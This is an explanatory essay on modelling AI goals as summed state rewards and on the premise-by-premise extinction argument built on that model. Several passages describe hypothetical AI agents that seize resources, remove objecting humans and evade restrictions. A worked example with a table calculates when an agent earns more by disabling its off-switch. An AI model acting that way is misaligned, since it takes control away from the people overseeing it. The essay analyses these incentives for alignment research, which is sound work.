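# Goals as reward functions over states, summed over a long horizon: a model used in arguments about AI risk

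## The reward-function model of a goal and the risk argument that uses it

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity begin with a powerful AI that pursues a goal slightly different from the one its designers intended. To check such an argument, we need a definition of a goal. A common definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Under this definition, a goal is a function that assigns a real number to every possible state of the world, and an AI with that goal chooses its actions to maximize the sum of these numbers over a long time.

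The reward-function model of a goal is a simplification, like the economist's model of a shopper who maximises utility. Its worth depends on whether the conclusions people draw from it still hold when they relax its assumptions. Checking this requires the full definition and the argument that uses it.

### States, policies and returns

A robot moves on a floor divided into a three-by-three grid of square cells. It starts in the bottom left cell, and its owner wants it in the top right one. At each time step it can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay put. These options are its *actions*, and the robot, which chooses among them, is the *agent*. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, uses a grid of this kind.

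A *state* is a full description of the modelled world at one moment. Here the only thing to describe is the robot's position, so there are nine states. Knox's other stock example for students in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* is a board game, where the state is the configuration of the board and an action is a legal move. In arguments about AI risk, the state has to cover much more, in principle everything that anybody could care about.

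A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "go right until you reach the wall, then go up". When the robot follows a policy, it produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states over time. The *reward function* r: S → ℝ assigns a real number to each state, where S is the set of all states and ℝ is the set of real numbers. For the robot, r is 1 in the top right cell and 0 in the other eight.

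The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of time steps whose rewards count. Let s_t be the state after t moves. The shortest route takes four moves, so with a horizon of ten the robot receives a reward of 1 at each step from the fourth to the tenth, and its return is 7. If it wastes two steps first, its return is 5. With a horizon of three, every policy has a return of 0, so the reward function doesn't favor any policy over another.

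One can also give later rewards less weight instead of cutting the sum off. A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each step's reward once for every step before it. If γ is 0.9, the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by 0.9, the third by 0.81, and so on without end. The direct route then has a return of 7.29 and the dithering one 5.90.

One complication remains. Suppose the wheels slip and one move in ten fails. The same policy can now produce many different trajectories, so the agent has to compare policies by their *expected* return, the average over those trajectories weighted by their probabilities. For the direct route and a horizon of ten that comes to about 6.56. With this the model is complete. An agent with reward function r and horizon T follows a policy π that achieves

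$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t)\right]$$

or, if it discounts,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(s_t)\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the trajectories that π can produce. The states, actions and transition probabilities together are called a Markov decision process, and r: S → ℝ is one standard way to specify a task in it. Variants are common. Van Roy, for example, starts with rewards that depend on both the state and the action, drops the action for simplicity, and then maximises the average reward per step over an endless run.

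In Van Roy's reward function for chess, a winning position is worth 1, a losing position −1 and every other position 0. The function assigns no separate value to the queen, but a player who maximises this reward will still protect her because that helps to win. A reason to do something because it serves a goal, and not for its own sake, is called an *instrumental incentive*. The risk argument depends on such incentives to explain how an AI could come to kill people even though its reward function doesn't include killing them.

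### Wants, specification and acquired goal

The phrase "the AI's goal" can mean three different things, and conflating them causes much confusion. It can mean what the designers want. It can also mean the *goal specification*, which is their attempt to describe what they want to the AI, either by writing a reward function or by training on one. Or it can mean the *acquired goal*, which is whatever goal best predicts the trained system's behaviour, if it has one at all.

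The story of King Midas illustrates the gap between what someone wants and what they specify. In Van Roy's telling, a genie grants the king's wish exactly as stated, that everything he touches turn to gold, and the king loses his food, his water and his daughter. Van Roy represents what is wanted as a "true" reward function r and what is specified as a "proxy" reward function r̂, both from S to ℝ. *Misspecification* is a difference between the two. Some differences are harmless, such as doubling every reward or adding 5 to each, because they leave the ranking of policies unchanged. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) think it is often right to treat a reward function as a proxy from the outset, since in practice nobody can write one that captures a complex real-world task perfectly.

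A specification can be wrong even when nobody has typed in a wrong number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour and pick the one they prefer. A program then fits a reward function under which the preferred stretches tend to have higher total reward, and a second round of training looks for a policy that maximises the fitted rewards. Van Roy describes a 2017 case in which Christiano and colleagues applied this method to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key, but the trained policy stalled at the top of the ladder. Van Roy explains that people had chosen partly by where a stretch of play was heading, and that the fitting procedure does not separate positions that are good in themselves from those that are good only as a step towards something else, so the fitted reward function rewarded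 standing on the ladder.

A trained system can also acquire a goal that differs from its specification, even when the specification is correct. Suppose the robot on the grid learns by trial and error to reach a treasure that is always in the top right cell. After training, it may head for the treasure or for the top right corner. Both habits earn the same rewards during training, but they lead the robot to different cells if the treasure is moved. Alignment researchers call it a failure of *outer alignment* when the specification differs from what the designers want, and a failure of *inner alignment* when the acquired goal differs from the specification.

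The reward-function model describes the specification, and so what an agent would do if it maximised exactly what its designers wrote down or trained on. Whether trained systems come close to doing this is an empirical question that no theorem about r̂ can settle.

### Four premises

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) set out the risk argument premise by premise. They consider it representative of earlier work by Nick Bostrom, Stephen Omohundro and Toby Ord, and do not claim that it is new or the best version. The argument covers only a powerful AI agent that people develop or release without meaning any harm, and whose goal differs from what they intended. It excludes deliberate misuse and the slower dangers of a world that grows too chaotic to steer. *Extinction Risks from AI* also stipulates that the agent can optimise as powerfully as one likes, and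 leaves open whether such an agent is realistic.

The conclusion is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The policy on the ladder is an ordinary case, since the fitted reward went up and the play got no better. Under the weak version of *Extinction-level Goodhart's law*, "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme," ends in human extinction. The argument's premises have to justify the large step from a stalled video game to that outcome.

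The first premise (A1) is that realistic attempts to specify our values fully will be imperfect. Kovarik and colleagues say this is because the things we care about, such as happiness or being alive, depend on abstractions that are hard to ground in fundamental physics. In their example, which goes back to Bostrom, an AI trained to maximise the number of smiling humans finds that filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans satisfies the specification even better.

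For A1 to make sense, a specification must be able to match or fail to match what the designers want. Two functions on the same set of states fit this well, because one can compare r̂ with r and look for states where they disagree. But the states must also be fine-grained enough for the error to be possible. Kovarik and colleagues therefore require that concepts such as "human" or "harm" not be primitive in any formal model that could inform us about the argument. A toy world in which the agent has two buttons, labelled "help" and "harm", fails this condition, because its designers could easily write a perfect specification without learning anything about our world.

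The second premise (A2) is that a misspecified goal, without further constraints, creates instrumental incentives to disrupt the environment, because an agent can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources. The tiny pictures are harmless in themselves, but making as many of them as possible may involve taking much of the Earth apart. The premise also applies to an AI that hacks itself and sets its own reward variable to the maximum, because it might still do best by ensuring its survival for a very long time or by running many fast copies of itself.

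A2 requires more of a definition of a goal than the other premises do. The agent's score has to depend on something in the world that resources can change, and more resources have to raise the score, or at least the chance of a better one. The score also has to cover enough of the future for the dismantling to raise it. A reward function on states of the world, summed over a long horizon, can meet these conditions but doesn't guarantee any of them. A2 also depends on the environment. The nine-cell floor has nothing to dismantle, so no reward function for the robot could lead to anything worse than the robot being in the wrong cell.

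It is odd that A2 mentions misspecification, because energy and raw materials would be just as useful to an agent with the right goal. An agent that maximised the true reward function would refrain from taking the Earth apart only because r gives very low numbers to states in which people are dead. The error that A1 predicts therefore matters mainly at the next step, where the agent should weigh human survival against further gains but has no adequate number for survival.

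The third premise (A3) is that disruption of this kind, taken to the extreme, would directly or indirectly cause human extinction. People depend on their bodies and surroundings to survive. They are also likely to object to disruption much too mild to kill them, which can give the agent a reason to remove them first. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to executing a criminal, which takes fewer resources than jailing him. An AI that preferred to confine people rather than kill them would already have absorbed a non-trivial part of human values, which is hard to count on given A1.

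A3 is mainly a claim about human bodies and human politics, and it depends little on how a goal is defined. It does require that "the extreme" exist. If the agent reaches a point where its score cannot improve, even in probability, it has no reason to go on and may stop long before anyone dies. The premise also means that the argument can be tested only in models with outcomes that stand for extinction, which a crash in a boat-racing game does not.

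One reply to A3 is to add an enormous penalty for human extinction to the reward function. This works in a simple simulated world, where a short formula can check whether the simulated people are dead. In the real world, the designers would have to specify what counts as a living human, which raises the problem in A1 again.

The fourth premise (A4) is that restrictions on what the agent may do will by default fail against a sufficiently powerful agent, because the real world offers many ways around them. This assumes that the restriction is separate from the goal, so that the agent better achieves its goal by evading the restriction. The reward-function model separates the two clearly, because the goal is whatever r̂ contains and any other restriction is an obstacle to it. If designers move the restriction into r̂, for example as a large negative reward for every state in which the robot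 has left its room, it becomes part of the specification, and A1 applies to it as it does to the rest of r̂. The separation is less clear if a goal can itself consist of rules about how to act.

Of the four premises, only A1 concerns the specification itself. A2, A3 and A4 concern whatever goal the agent actually pursues, so the argument can still hold if training produces an acquired goal that differs from the specification, even a flawless one. In that case, however, the argument requires a further reason to believe that A2 applies to the acquired goal, and the mathematics of reward functions does not provide one.

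### Two readings of "any goal is dangerous"

The weak version of the law contains two quantities, a goal specification G and an amount of optimisation power O, and a good deal hangs on the order in which one introduces them. Kovarik distinguishes the weak version from a *uniform* one:

- Weak: for virtually every G there is an O such that pursuing G with power O leads to extinction.
- Uniform: there is an O such that, for virtually every G, pursuing G with power O or more leads to extinction.

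In the weak version, each goal has its own threshold. One goal might become lethal at a power of 10 on some imaginary scale, another at 1,000 and another at a million. In the uniform version, a single threshold applies to every goal. The weak version implies the uniform one if the list of goals is finite and each goal stays lethal at every power above its threshold, because the largest threshold on the list then works for all of them. With infinitely many goals, the thresholds may increase without limit, so the weak version can be true while the uniform version is false.

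Neither version specifies how high the thresholds are, so someone can accept the weak version and still believe that AI poses no actual danger of extinction. The lethal amounts of power may be out of reach in practice. Designers may also choose goals that do not invite unlimited optimisation, or notice when things start to get worse and correct the specification before continuing. In *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a sequence of posts that overlaps with the paper, Kovarik counts this as an advantage of the weak version, because people who disagree about AI risk might still agree on it. The uniform version is no more alarming by itself, since its single threshold could be just as far out of reach.

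A quantitative version of the argument would settle the practical question by relating how well a goal is specified to how much optimisation power is safe. Kovarik wants to know three thresholds for a given goal: where more optimisation starts to do harm, where the result becomes worse than no optimisation at all, and where people die out. People will notice the harm in time to fix the goal if these thresholds are far apart, but may not if they are close together. The four premises do not determine how far apart they are.

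### How much hangs on the reward function

Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether even the weak version is true. They say they defined the claim loosely on purpose, and leave a formal definition to future work. They assume only that a goal ranks the options well enough to single out a best action or set of actions, and they do not equate goal specifications with reward functions. They note that a goal could be based on a moral rule or on a comparison of outcomes.

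Kovarik did use the reward function elsewhere, as an example. In May 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published its communications strategy (MIRI, 2024), and a critic in the online discussion complained that the institute's arguments for doom were too informal to pin down. Kovarik replied with a short version of the extinction argument. In a footnote he said that most reasonable definitions of a goal specification should work, and gave a simple one in which a function assigns a real number to each state and the AI maximises the sum of those numbers over any long time horizon.

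The same reply explains what "virtually any" is meant to exclude. Some trivial reward functions are harmless, such as one that gives every state the same number, so that the agent may as well act at random, or one in the spirit of "shut down now or pay a huge penalty". Apart from these cases, Kovarik reads the claim as one about difficulty, meaning that even if our whole civilisation worked on nothing else for five years, it would fail to find a specification that is safe to maximise. This is much stronger than A1, the claim that our attempts will be imperfect.

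The footnote gives no argument for the claim that most reasonable definitions of a goal would serve equally well. The claim is weakest for A2. If an agent gains nothing from further resources under some definition, it has no instrumental reason to take them, however badly its designers have described what they want.

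## What the states, the real numbers, the sum and the long horizon each contribute

Whether an agent gains anything from further resources depends on details that are easy to miss in a one-line definition of its goal. The reward-function model combines four separate assumptions: states have value, that value is a real number, the values are added up, and the sum covers a long time. We can change any one of these while keeping the others, and small examples are enough to show the effect.

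### States

Suppose designers want an office robot to keep a cup of coffee on a desk, but they can check only the picture from its camera. They could give a reward of 1 for every picture that shows a cup on the desk and 0 for every other picture. Each picture is an *observation*, the part of the state that reaches the agent's sensors. Many states can produce the same observation. For example, a good photograph of the cup, taped in front of the lens, produces the same picture as the cup itself. A reward function on observations therefore has to give both the same reward, while a reward function on states can give 1 to the cup and 0 to the photograph.

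Rewards on observations are a special case of rewards on states. If f(s) is the observation that state s produces, and g assigns a number to each observation, then r(s) = g(f(s)) is a reward function on states that is constant across states that look alike. It cannot express a goal that treats look-alike states differently, as many human goals do. For example, a picture of an office may be black because it is night or because the office has burnt down.

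Defining rewards over states instead of observations removes the incentive to fool sensors only in theory, because designers still have to compute each reward from something they can measure. The risk argument doesn't depend much on this difference, though. A robot rewarded for what its camera shows might tape a photograph over the lens, but it would still have a reason to keep the camera running and the tape in place for as long as possible.

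One could also use a function that assigns a single number to each trajectory, or complete history. The return is one such function, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses it to represent what a designer wants. But most functions on trajectories are not sums of state rewards, and this difference affects behaviour.

Suppose an agent can move between three rooms, A, B and C, and at each step can stay where it is or go to either of the other two. It starts in A and circles A, B, C, A, B, C forever. A reward function on the rooms makes this policy optimal only if all three rooms have the same reward. If A is worth 3, B 2 and C 1, for example, 300 steps of circling earn 600, while 300 steps in A earn 900. In general, the agent can reach the room with the highest reward in one step and stay there, earning that reward at every later step. Circling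 does as well only if every room on the circle has that same reward. This also holds with discounting, because every step still has a positive weight. But if all three rewards are equal, every other policy is optimal too, so the reward function gives the agent no reason to circle.

Restricting reward to states therefore rules out circling, a simple and possible behaviour, except under a reward function that allows everything. A function on trajectories rules out no such behaviour, since it can assign 1 to the circling history and 0 to all others.

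Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, illustrates the same contrast with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller cares only about places, the trip has cost $150 and achieved nothing, but a traveller who cares about trajectories may like making the round trip.

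Ngo also raises a difficulty for the version with states. Outside toy models, nobody returns to exactly the same state, since a traveller comes home older and with memories of the trip. If the states record such details, "in A for the second time" can have a different reward from "in A for the first time", and circling can be optimal. The three-room result therefore depends on how coarsely the modeller describes the world, and the modeller can weaken it by adding memory to the state. In a later note at the start of the essay, Ngo says he is no longer confident that his two definitions of preference are useful, though he stands by the essay's general argument. The three-room arithmetic doesn't depend on either definition.

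### Real numbers

Any two real numbers are equal or one is larger, so an agent with a reward function can rank any two states, even ones as different as two careers or two catastrophes. This is a substantial assumption about goals, and the averaging step adds a stronger one, that enough gain can make up for any loss.

Knox illustrates this with a self-driving car. A successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. The order is right. But consider a gamble with a 90% chance of a successful trip and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 9 − 5 = 4, so the car sets off, although the people it serves would much rather that it stayed parked. The car is indifferent between driving and staying parked when the chance of a crash is one in six. In general, if the returns satisfy a < b < c, the agent is indifferent between b for certain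 and a gamble that yields c with probability

$$p = \frac{b-a}{c-a}$$

and a otherwise. Such a p always exists, whatever a stands for.

Knox and his colleagues looked for mistakes of this kind in published reward functions for autonomous driving. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher return, so even the order was wrong. In the simplest case, if each stretch of progress adds 1 and a crash subtracts 1, a car that completes four stretches and then crashes gets 3, while the parked car gets 0.

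A larger penalty for causing a death lowers the risk of death the agent will accept for a given gain, but not to zero. Suppose a person's death counts as −1,000,000 and the agent can gain at most 1,000 in other ways. It will accept a risk of death of about one in a thousand for the full gain. A rule such as "never trade a life for money" needs something other than a single real number, for example a ranking that compares outcomes by deaths first and uses money only to break ties. A large enough penalty can imitate the rule when the possible gains and probabilities are limited, but the imitation may fail when the agent can find larger gains than the designers had in mind. In the extinction argument, other gains outweigh human survival in this way.

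### Changes to the numbers that leave the best policy alone

Some of the information in the reward numbers doesn't affect what the agent does. Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Adding a constant c raises every policy's return by the same amount, which is cT over a fixed horizon of T steps and c/(1 − γ) with a discount factor γ.

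So a negative reward is not in itself a punishment, and zero has no special meaning. A definition of catastrophe therefore needs reference points from outside the reward function, and Marklund and colleagues supply two. The first is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The second, which they call the *orthogonal value*, is the expected return of a trajectory unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase brings the return below the first value but leaves it far above the second. An outcome is more catastrophic the further its return falls from the first value towards the second.

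Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if every trajectory has the same number of rewarded steps. Knox considers a robot that receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, where the task ends. Its return is minus the number of steps it takes, so the best policy is to go straight to the goal. If we add 2 to every reward, the robot receives 1 for each step, and the best policy is to stay away from the goal for ever, because reaching it still ends the task. This cannot happen under the definition with a fixed T, because rewards are still counted after the robot arrives. But a designer can easily reintroduce the problem by writing a program that stops counting rewards when somebody switches the robot off.

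Changing the rewards can change the goal even if the states stay in the same order. For example, some learning programs clip large rewards to a standard range. Suppose a collision counts as −1,000,000 and reaching the destination counts as 1. If rewards are clipped to lie between −1 and 1, the collision counts as only −1. It still ranks below an arrival, but a single arrival is now enough to cancel it in the sum.

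A less obvious harmless change comes from attempts to help an agent learn. When the real reward is rare, designers often add small rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*, which can go badly wrong. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

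Klassen reduces the case to four places in a row, with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move between places has a reward of −1, except the last move, into the goal, which has a reward of 100. If we add 3 to the reward for every move to the right, a move to the right earns 2 and a move to the left earns −1. Each trip right and back then earns 1, and the cyclist can repeat it without end. If we instead give the four places heights of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and add the change in height to the reward for each move, a move to the right still earns 2, but a move to the left earns −4. The round trip then earns −2, the same as with no added reward.

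The heights are called a *potential function*, written Φ: S → ℝ. With discounting, the added reward for a move from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Along a trajectory each state's potential enters twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, with opposite signs and equal weights. Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})\bigr] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

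The agent has no control over where it starts, so this kind of shaping raises or lowers the return of every policy by the same amount. It keeps the best policy best and, as Klassen notes, keeps nearly optimal policies nearly optimal, which matters for any imperfect agent. In an undiscounted sum with a finite horizon, the potential of the final state doesn't cancel, so Φ must also have the same value in every state where the sum can end. Otherwise the agent can increase its return by finishing in a state with higher potential.

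Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the shaping result and a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the rewards other than positive rescaling and potential-based shaping may make a bad policy look best. Adding a constant to every reward is a case of potential-based shaping, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If Φ has the same value k in every state, each reward changes by (γ − 1)k, so when γ is 0.9, a k of −50 adds 5 to every reward. Most other potentials produce an added reward that depends on two successive states, so a reward function on single states can use only some of them.

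The converse concerns changes that are safe in every environment. Many more changes are safe in one particular environment, and Skalse and colleagues characterise all of them as the changes that leave the same actions best. For example, the designers of the robot on the nine-cell floor, with a discount factor of 0.9, might mistakenly give a reward of 0.1 to the two cells next to the goal. This change is neither rescaling nor shaping, but the best routes stay the same because a robot that waits next to the goal earns 0.1 a step when it could be earning 1.

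In other environments, a mistake of that type is ruinous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an environment in which the agent cannot stay in the most valuable state. It passes from a common state, worth 0, through an intermediate state, worth −1, to the goal, worth a large number M, and then falls back to the common state. They score policies by the average reward per step over an endless run. If M is 20 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state, one lap takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step. Suppose the proxy reward gives the intermediate state 1, a twentieth of the value of the goal. Under the proxy, a lap earns about 0.21 a step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 a step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the lowest average any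 policy can have.

So comparing r̂ and r entry by entry does not show how much a misspecification matters. Two reward functions that differ in every entry can still describe the same goal. Changing a single entry can also lead the agent to opposite behaviour, depending on which states it can reach and how long it can stay in them.

### The sum

In the coffee example, suppose the reward is 1 for each step at which a cup of coffee stands on the desk and 0 otherwise, over a horizon of 1,000 steps. The robot delivers the cup at step 5. If the cup stays there, the return is 996. If someone clears it away at step 50, the return is 45. Guarding the cup therefore gains the robot 951, and it has to keep running to do so. If the cup must contain coffee to count, the robot would also lose reward by letting anyone drink it.

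If the reward is instead 1 at the step when the coffee first arrives and 0 at every other step, both histories have a return of 1. After step 5, the robot's return stays the same whether someone clears the cup away, drinks the coffee or unplugs the robot. "Bring me a coffee" could describe either goal, but only the first gives the robot a reason to protect anything after delivery.

A reward on states can single out the first delivery of coffee only if the state records whether coffee has arrived before. Without this record, the robot can earn the reward again by taking the cup away and bringing it back. If it first delivers at step 5 and each round trip takes ten steps, it collects 100 rewards by step 1,000.

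Framing the reward as a mild penalty for delay does not help either. If a designer gives −1 for each step without coffee on the desk and 0 for each step with it, every reward is 1 lower than in the original scheme. The returns are now −4 and −955, and the difference is still 951.

The sum also differs from a goal that depends only on the final state. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), a post on the Alignment Forum, studies an agent in a world without chance that values only the state at a final time T. In the three rooms, such an agent can circle for 299 steps without losing any value, as long as it is in the best room at step 300. Under a sum, every step in a worse room adds less to the total than a step in the best room would.

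Valuing only the final state still limits which policies can be optimal. Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other in one step, and its policy is to stay where it is. Staying is optimal from a given state only if no final state is better than that one, so the policy is optimal from every state only if all final states are equally good. The post contrasts this with a model in which one can choose the rewards at earlier steps freely. In that model, any policy is optimal for some rewards, because one can reward it at each step for doing whatever it does. A sum of rewards r(s) lies between these two models, because it counts every step but must give each state the same reward every time.

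Professional designers of reward functions often forget that the rewards will be summed. Knox reports a study in which experts wrote rewards for a creature that needs both food and water in a small simulated world. Most of them (83%) ordered the states by how desirable they were. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both. These values are sensible as a description of how good each condition is, but a creature that stays by the water collects 0.3 at every step, and if the food is far away, the total can favour never going to eat. When the food and water were 15 steps apart, 53% of the experts had written a reward function whose best policy did the task badly.

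### The long horizon

An agent can start work now and earn 1 at every step, or it can spend 20 steps building a machine, earning nothing, and then earn 3 at every step. Over a horizon of T steps, where T is at least 20, working at once returns T and building returns 3(T − 20). The two are equal at T = 30, and building returns more at any longer horizon. At T = 1,000, building returns 2,940 and working at once returns 1,000. The reward function is the same at every horizon and gives no reward for building itself, so building is instrumentally useful only because the agent counts enough of the future.

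With an infinite horizon and no discounting, both returns are infinite and the agent cannot choose between them. A discount factor avoids this. Working at once then returns 1/(1 − γ). The machine earns its first reward at step 21, where the weight is γ²⁰, so building returns 3γ²⁰/(1 − γ). Building wins if

$$3\gamma^{20} > 1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma > 3^{-1/20} \approx 0.947.$$

People often convert a discount factor into an *effective horizon* of 1/(1 − γ) steps. This is the sum of all the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth the same as an undiscounted reward of 1 at each of that many steps. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps, 0.99 to 100 and 0.999 to 1,000. The conversion is rough because the weights never reach zero. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37% of its value. In the building example, the threshold of 0.947 corresponds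 to an effective horizon of about 19 steps, which is less than the time it takes to build the machine. With a sharp cut-off, T had to exceed 30. The effective horizon can be shorter because the many rewards far beyond it still add up, even though each has a small weight.

Knox calculates how long a reward takes to lose 90% of its value for a self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 it takes 2.2 seconds, with 0.99 it takes 23 seconds, and with 0.999 it takes almost four minutes. He also warns against confusing the discount factor in the problem, which helps define the best policy, with the one in the learning program, which researchers usually set lower to keep training stable. In the deep reinforcement learning papers he has seen, the second is usually at most 0.99. A short effective horizon in the training program therefore doesn't show that the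 designers wanted a short-sighted agent.

When an agent maximizes its average reward per step over an endless run, as in the example with the intermediate state, building is the better choice whether it takes 20 steps or 20 million, because no finite delay affects the average. With a fixed horizon, the best action depends on how many steps remain. An agent that would build at the start should not begin building with 25 steps left, so it has to keep track of time. A discounting agent doesn't have to, because it faces the same choice at every step.

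A long horizon makes protection from being switched off valuable, as well as resources. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step it works, but at the start of every step there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off for good, after which it earns 0. It can remove this risk, say by disabling the switch, but this takes 10 steps in which it earns nothing and may still be switched off.

If the agent ignores the switch, it is still running at step t with probability 0.99^t, and its expected return is

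$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} 0.99^{t} = 99\,(1-0.99^{T}).$$

If it disables the switch first, it survives the ten unpaid steps with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, and then works undisturbed for the remaining T − 10 steps. Its expected return is about 0.904(T − 10). The choice between the two depends on T:

| Horizon T | Ignore the switch | Disable it first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.0 | 9.0 |
| 58 | 43.73 | 43.41 |
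| 59 | 44.28 | 44.31 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 81.4 |
| 1,000 | 99.0 | 895.3 |

When T is 59 or more, disabling the switch yields more total reward than leaving it alone. With discounting over an infinite horizon, the threshold is a γ of about 0.976, or an effective horizon of about 41 steps.

If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected return never reaches 99, however long the horizon, because a constant risk of shutdown gives later rewards the same falling weights as a discount factor of 0.99. Disabling the switch in effect lengthens the agent's horizon, which is worth little if T is small. Multiplying the reward for work by a thousand would not move the threshold, since rescaling leaves the comparison unchanged. Whether disabling the switch is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk, the work given up to remove it, and T.

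T counts steps, not years, so whether a horizon is long depends on the agent's speed. An agent that makes ten decisions a second reaches step 59 in about six seconds. Proposals to train AI systems on short horizons therefore need a horizon that is short relative to what the system could accomplish within it.

In this example, the agent has an incentive to spend ten steps on the switch because being off is worth 0 and working is worth 1. The reward function assigns no value to the switch itself. If both states were worth 1, the agent would have no reason to spend those steps, whatever its horizon, and if being off were worth 2, it would get more reward from being switched off. A long horizon magnifies any difference in r between running and not running, whichever it favours. Theorems about power-seeking address how often that difference favours running across the reward functions an AI might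 have.

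## Which goals can be written as summed rewards over states

A theorem about reward functions applies to an AI only if some reward function expresses the AI's goal. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, conjectured that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward, which is a number the agent receives. This is called the *reward hypothesis*. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) prove which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to be true of it, but they neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis itself.

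A goal must be defined without rewards before one can test whether rewards can express it. One way is to define it as a ranking of histories. Since outcomes can depend on chance, the ranking also has to cover *lotteries* over histories, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. The ranking doesn't depend on the environment, which determines only which lotteries the agent can bring about. A reward function expresses the goal if one policy has a higher expected total reward than another exactly when it produces a higher-ranked lottery.

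Most of the theorems concern *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step, including the action. Rewards on states alone, r: S → ℝ, are a special case, so they cannot express any goal that Markov rewards on the same states cannot. Markov rewards can express slightly more. For example, a reward for the moves A to B, B to C and C to A makes an agent circle three rooms, which a reward on the rooms cannot do. If the state also records the agent's last move, rewards on states can express the same goals as Markov rewards.

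### Four axioms that yield a utility

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking of lotteries can be produced by giving each outcome a number and comparing the lotteries' probability-weighted averages if and only if the ranking satisfies four axioms. *Completeness* requires the ranking to compare any two lotteries. It may rank them as equal but must not leave them uncompared. Some proposals for safer AI deliberately drop this axiom. *Transitivity* requires that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

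*Independence* requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which you prefer. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate, whatever the coin's bias. *Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain.

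If a ranking satisfies all four, some *utility function* u gives every history a number such that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The ranking determines these numbers except for a positive factor multiplying all of them and a constant added to each.

Some ordinary goals break these axioms. The rule "never trade a life for money" breaks continuity, because no sum justifies even a tiny chance of a death. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit on an average can break independence. Suppose a self-driving taxi should earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Driving fast earns 10 and uses 12 units, driving slowly earns 4 and uses 8, and staying in the garage earns and uses nothing. Driving slowly is better, because driving fast exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides each morning whether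 the taxi goes out or stays in the garage. Driving fast then earns 5 on average and uses 6 units, while driving slowly earns 2 and uses 4. Both are within the limit, so driving fast is now better, and mixing both options with the same third one has reversed their order.

The ranking in the taxi example also violates continuity. Suppose driving at a steady speed earns 5 and uses exactly 10 units, which is the limit. Driving steadily is better than staying in the garage, and staying in the garage is better than driving fast, because driving fast exceeds the limit. But adding any chance of driving fast to driving steadily pushes the average above 10, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as staying in the garage.

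Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider an agent with several reward functions and a rule that combines their expected returns into one ranking of policies. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce that ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the returns. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes ranking policies by one return and breaking ties with another, maximising the lowest return, counting how many returns reach a target, and maximising one return while keeping another at or above a minimum.

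If a goal puts avoiding deaths first and uses money only to break ties, giving deaths a heavy weight doesn't capture it. Suppose a designer gives deaths a weight of a million. An agent that can randomise will have pairs of policies whose earnings differ by a fixed amount but whose risks of death differ arbitrarily little. In some of these pairs, the riskier policy earns more, and the extra money exceeds a million times the difference in risk. The weighted sum then ranks the riskier policy higher, although the goal ranks it lower.

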